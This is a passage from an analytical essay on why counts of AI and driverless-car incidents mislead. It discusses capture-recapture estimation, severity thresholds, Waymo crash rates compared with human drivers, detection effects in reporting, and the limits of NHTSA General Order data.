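A researcher who ignored severity would estimate 133 injuries and miss a third of the total. Severe cases increase the overlap between the lists, which makes both look more complete than they are. Estimating severe and minor injuries separately gives the right answer, but the minor-injury estimate depends on only six cases that appear on both lists. That estimate would be 240 with four such cases and 120 with eight.

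News coverage also makes a crash more likely to be reported to NHTSA, because a news story counts as notice under the General Order and Ford searches the news for crashes. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of crashes based on news stories and General Order reports would therefore be too low.

Failing to recognise the same event on both lists has the opposite effect. In the first example, if the researcher spotted only 15 of the 20 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. This would be a serious problem for an estimate based on the two main public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the two collections define incidents slightly differently. The OECD's monitor also picks up stories that combine several events,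 and the AI Incident Database sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

Loose matching can also hide gaps in reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It counted a filing as a match if the filing disclosed the relevant type of risk, even if it did not adequately describe the incident. This rule is reasonable for a study of risk disclosure, but it would inflate the overlap in a capture-recapture estimate.

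Using more lists helps researchers test whether some lists tend to include the same events, because there are more combinations to compare. Four lists produce 15 observable combinations, such as "on the first and third only". *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses four lists to estimate how many fatal incidents at sea no source recorded. Its model accounts for the severity problem by letting an incident's chance of being on each list vary with the number of deaths. Police, insurers, hospitals and NHTSA could in principle supply four such lists for car crashes.

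Comparing lists of incidents, however many there are, cannot account for events that had no chance of appearing on any of them. Both AI databases depend largely on news coverage, so comparing them would not show how many failures only the developer saw.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well news coverage tracks incidents that companies must report. It compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while California had at least one reported collision in every month. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for delays in news coverage barely strengthened the correlation.

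This comparison does not measure the undercount, because the database also covers incidents outside California and the state's list includes even the slightest scrapes. The paper's exact figures also need some caution, because it counts 85 months between dates that are 74 months apart. But the gap is wide enough that the number of news stories is a poor guide to how often an AI system fails.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

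Crashes by human drivers also go unreported. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate published by NHTSA that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone. Operators of driverless taxis are legally required to report crashes, and their cars record what happens. A fair comparison has to apply the same severity threshold to both.

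Without one, the answer can be the opposite of the truth. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 455 crashes reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 in which a Waymo car had no driver or operator. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in those years, so they had roughly nine reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same cities. These figures make Waymo's cars look more than twice as dangerous as human drivers.

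Teoh and colleagues, who work for or with IIHS, kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but slightly above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

Other researchers, including Waymo's own in several studies, add an estimate of unreported crashes to the figures for human drivers. The first Waymo study covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

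The correction works only if the crashes that people don't report to the police resemble the minor ones that companies report. Doubling the human rate, for example, gives 8.1 crashes per million miles, slightly below Waymo's uncorrected rate of nine. But many of Waymo's reports describe contact so slight that a human driver might not consider it a crash.

Researchers can also limit the comparison to serious outcomes, such as air bag deployments, which the police rarely miss. This leaves few crashes to study. Even across all severities, the IIHS study had only two cases of a driverless Waymo rear-ending another vehicle in a two-vehicle crash.

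Insurance claims can be counted without police records. A study that Waymo published in 2024 covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims also miss some incidents, since two drivers may settle a small dent in cash. People are probably less likely to do that with a taxi company, which would make Waymo's record look worse than it is.

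The IIHS method depends on narratives that the operators wrote. Jang, who lists no employer, had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of narrative. The company's form named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model judged 240 of them not worth reporting to the police. The narrative did not mention the police in 237 of those 240. People who read only the narratives would also miss that the form named a police agency.

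According to Jang, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the IIHS team judged too minor to report. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes and all of those police-involved crashes counted, Waymo's rate would roughly double to about 2.5 per million miles. That is still well below 4.06, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often still holds, but the 68% reduction is less certain than its confidence interval (60% to 75%) suggests.

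Thresholds that seem objective can also work differently for driverless and human crashes. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck removed only the automated vehicle, and 159 in which one removed the other party's. Operators often tow a car that cannot drive itself home, however slight the damage. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash qualified.

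Injuries have a similar problem, because an empty taxi has no occupants who could be injured. In Jang's comparison of serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of crashes involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless vehicles carrying passengers. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference.

Jang's main method compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles rather than the number of crashes, so it does not need mileage and can include operators that keep theirs private. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them, while for human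 drivers the two numbers are equal.

That last ratio looks good for driverless cars, but they could also achieve it by braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them. The mix of crashes also can't be used to determine the crash rate, because a fleet with twice as many of every kind of crash would have the same mix.

### When better detection looks like worse safety

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on three things:

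reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes reported

Suppose a carmaker's fleet drives the same distance in each of two years. In the first year it has 1,000 reportable crashes, and the carmaker learns of 30% of them and files 300 reports. The carmaker then adds automatic crash messages to its cars and improves its software. In the second year the fleet has 800 crashes, and the carmaker learns of 60% of them and files 480 reports. Crashes have fallen by 20%, but reports have risen by 60%.

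The FDA saw a much larger increase in reporting when it set up MedSun, a network of more than 350 hospitals and other health care facilities, to reduce under-reporting. It had previously received 0.045 reports per hospital, according to GAO, and within the network it received about 7.5 per hospital each year. GAO does not give a period for the earlier figure, and the hospitals in the network may have been unusually diligent. But a difference of more than 160-fold is too large to attribute to more dangerous devices.

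The rise in reports about the da Vinci surgical robot is hard to interpret. The FDA received 1,595 reports in 2012 and 3,697 in the first ten months of 2013, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. But from 2007 to 2013, the rate of injuries and deaths was fairly stable at about 83 per 100,000 operations, according to the analysis that the legal review cites. Most of the reports in that analysis described malfunctions. Surgeons were also using the robot more, and the press was paying more attention to it, so the surge is weak evidence that the robot had become more dangerous.

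Late reports bias trends downward. In Everhart and colleagues' study, 9% of device reports took more than 180 days, so anyone who counted events soon after they happened would have missed these and might have concluded that devices were getting safer. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by estimating the usual delay and adding the reports they expect to arrive later.

A change in reporting rules, like a change in detection, can alter the number of reported incidents. For example, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of Level 2 tow-away crashes in June 2025.

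### What General Order data cannot show

NHTSA knows only the first term in the formula, the number of reports. It describes the General Order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. In 2026 it declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements, saying this would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

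The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the data lack context without vehicle numbers or mileage and are not good enough for valid statistical comparisons. The Alliance is right, but it did not recommend that NHTSA collect mileage.

IIHS wants companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so the evidence that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers applies only to Waymo and relies on the company's own mileage figures.

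Operators also fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might think the sample covered the whole industry.

Mileage would not be enough to rank companies even if all of them reported it. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit, so researchers cannot tell how much of the difference in crash rates comes from the roads.

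For Level 2 cars, the relevant distance is miles driven with the system on, and drivers tend to use it on motorways, where crashes are less frequent. NHTSA would also need to know what share of crashes each carmaker detects, which varies widely with the cars' telemetry. Suppose one carmaker files 300 reports for 100 million miles of Level 2 driving and detects 90% of its crashes, while another files 30 reports for 30 million miles and detects 20%. The first has three reports per million miles and the second has one, so the second appears three times as safe. After correcting for detection, the first has 3.3 crashes per million miles and the second has five.
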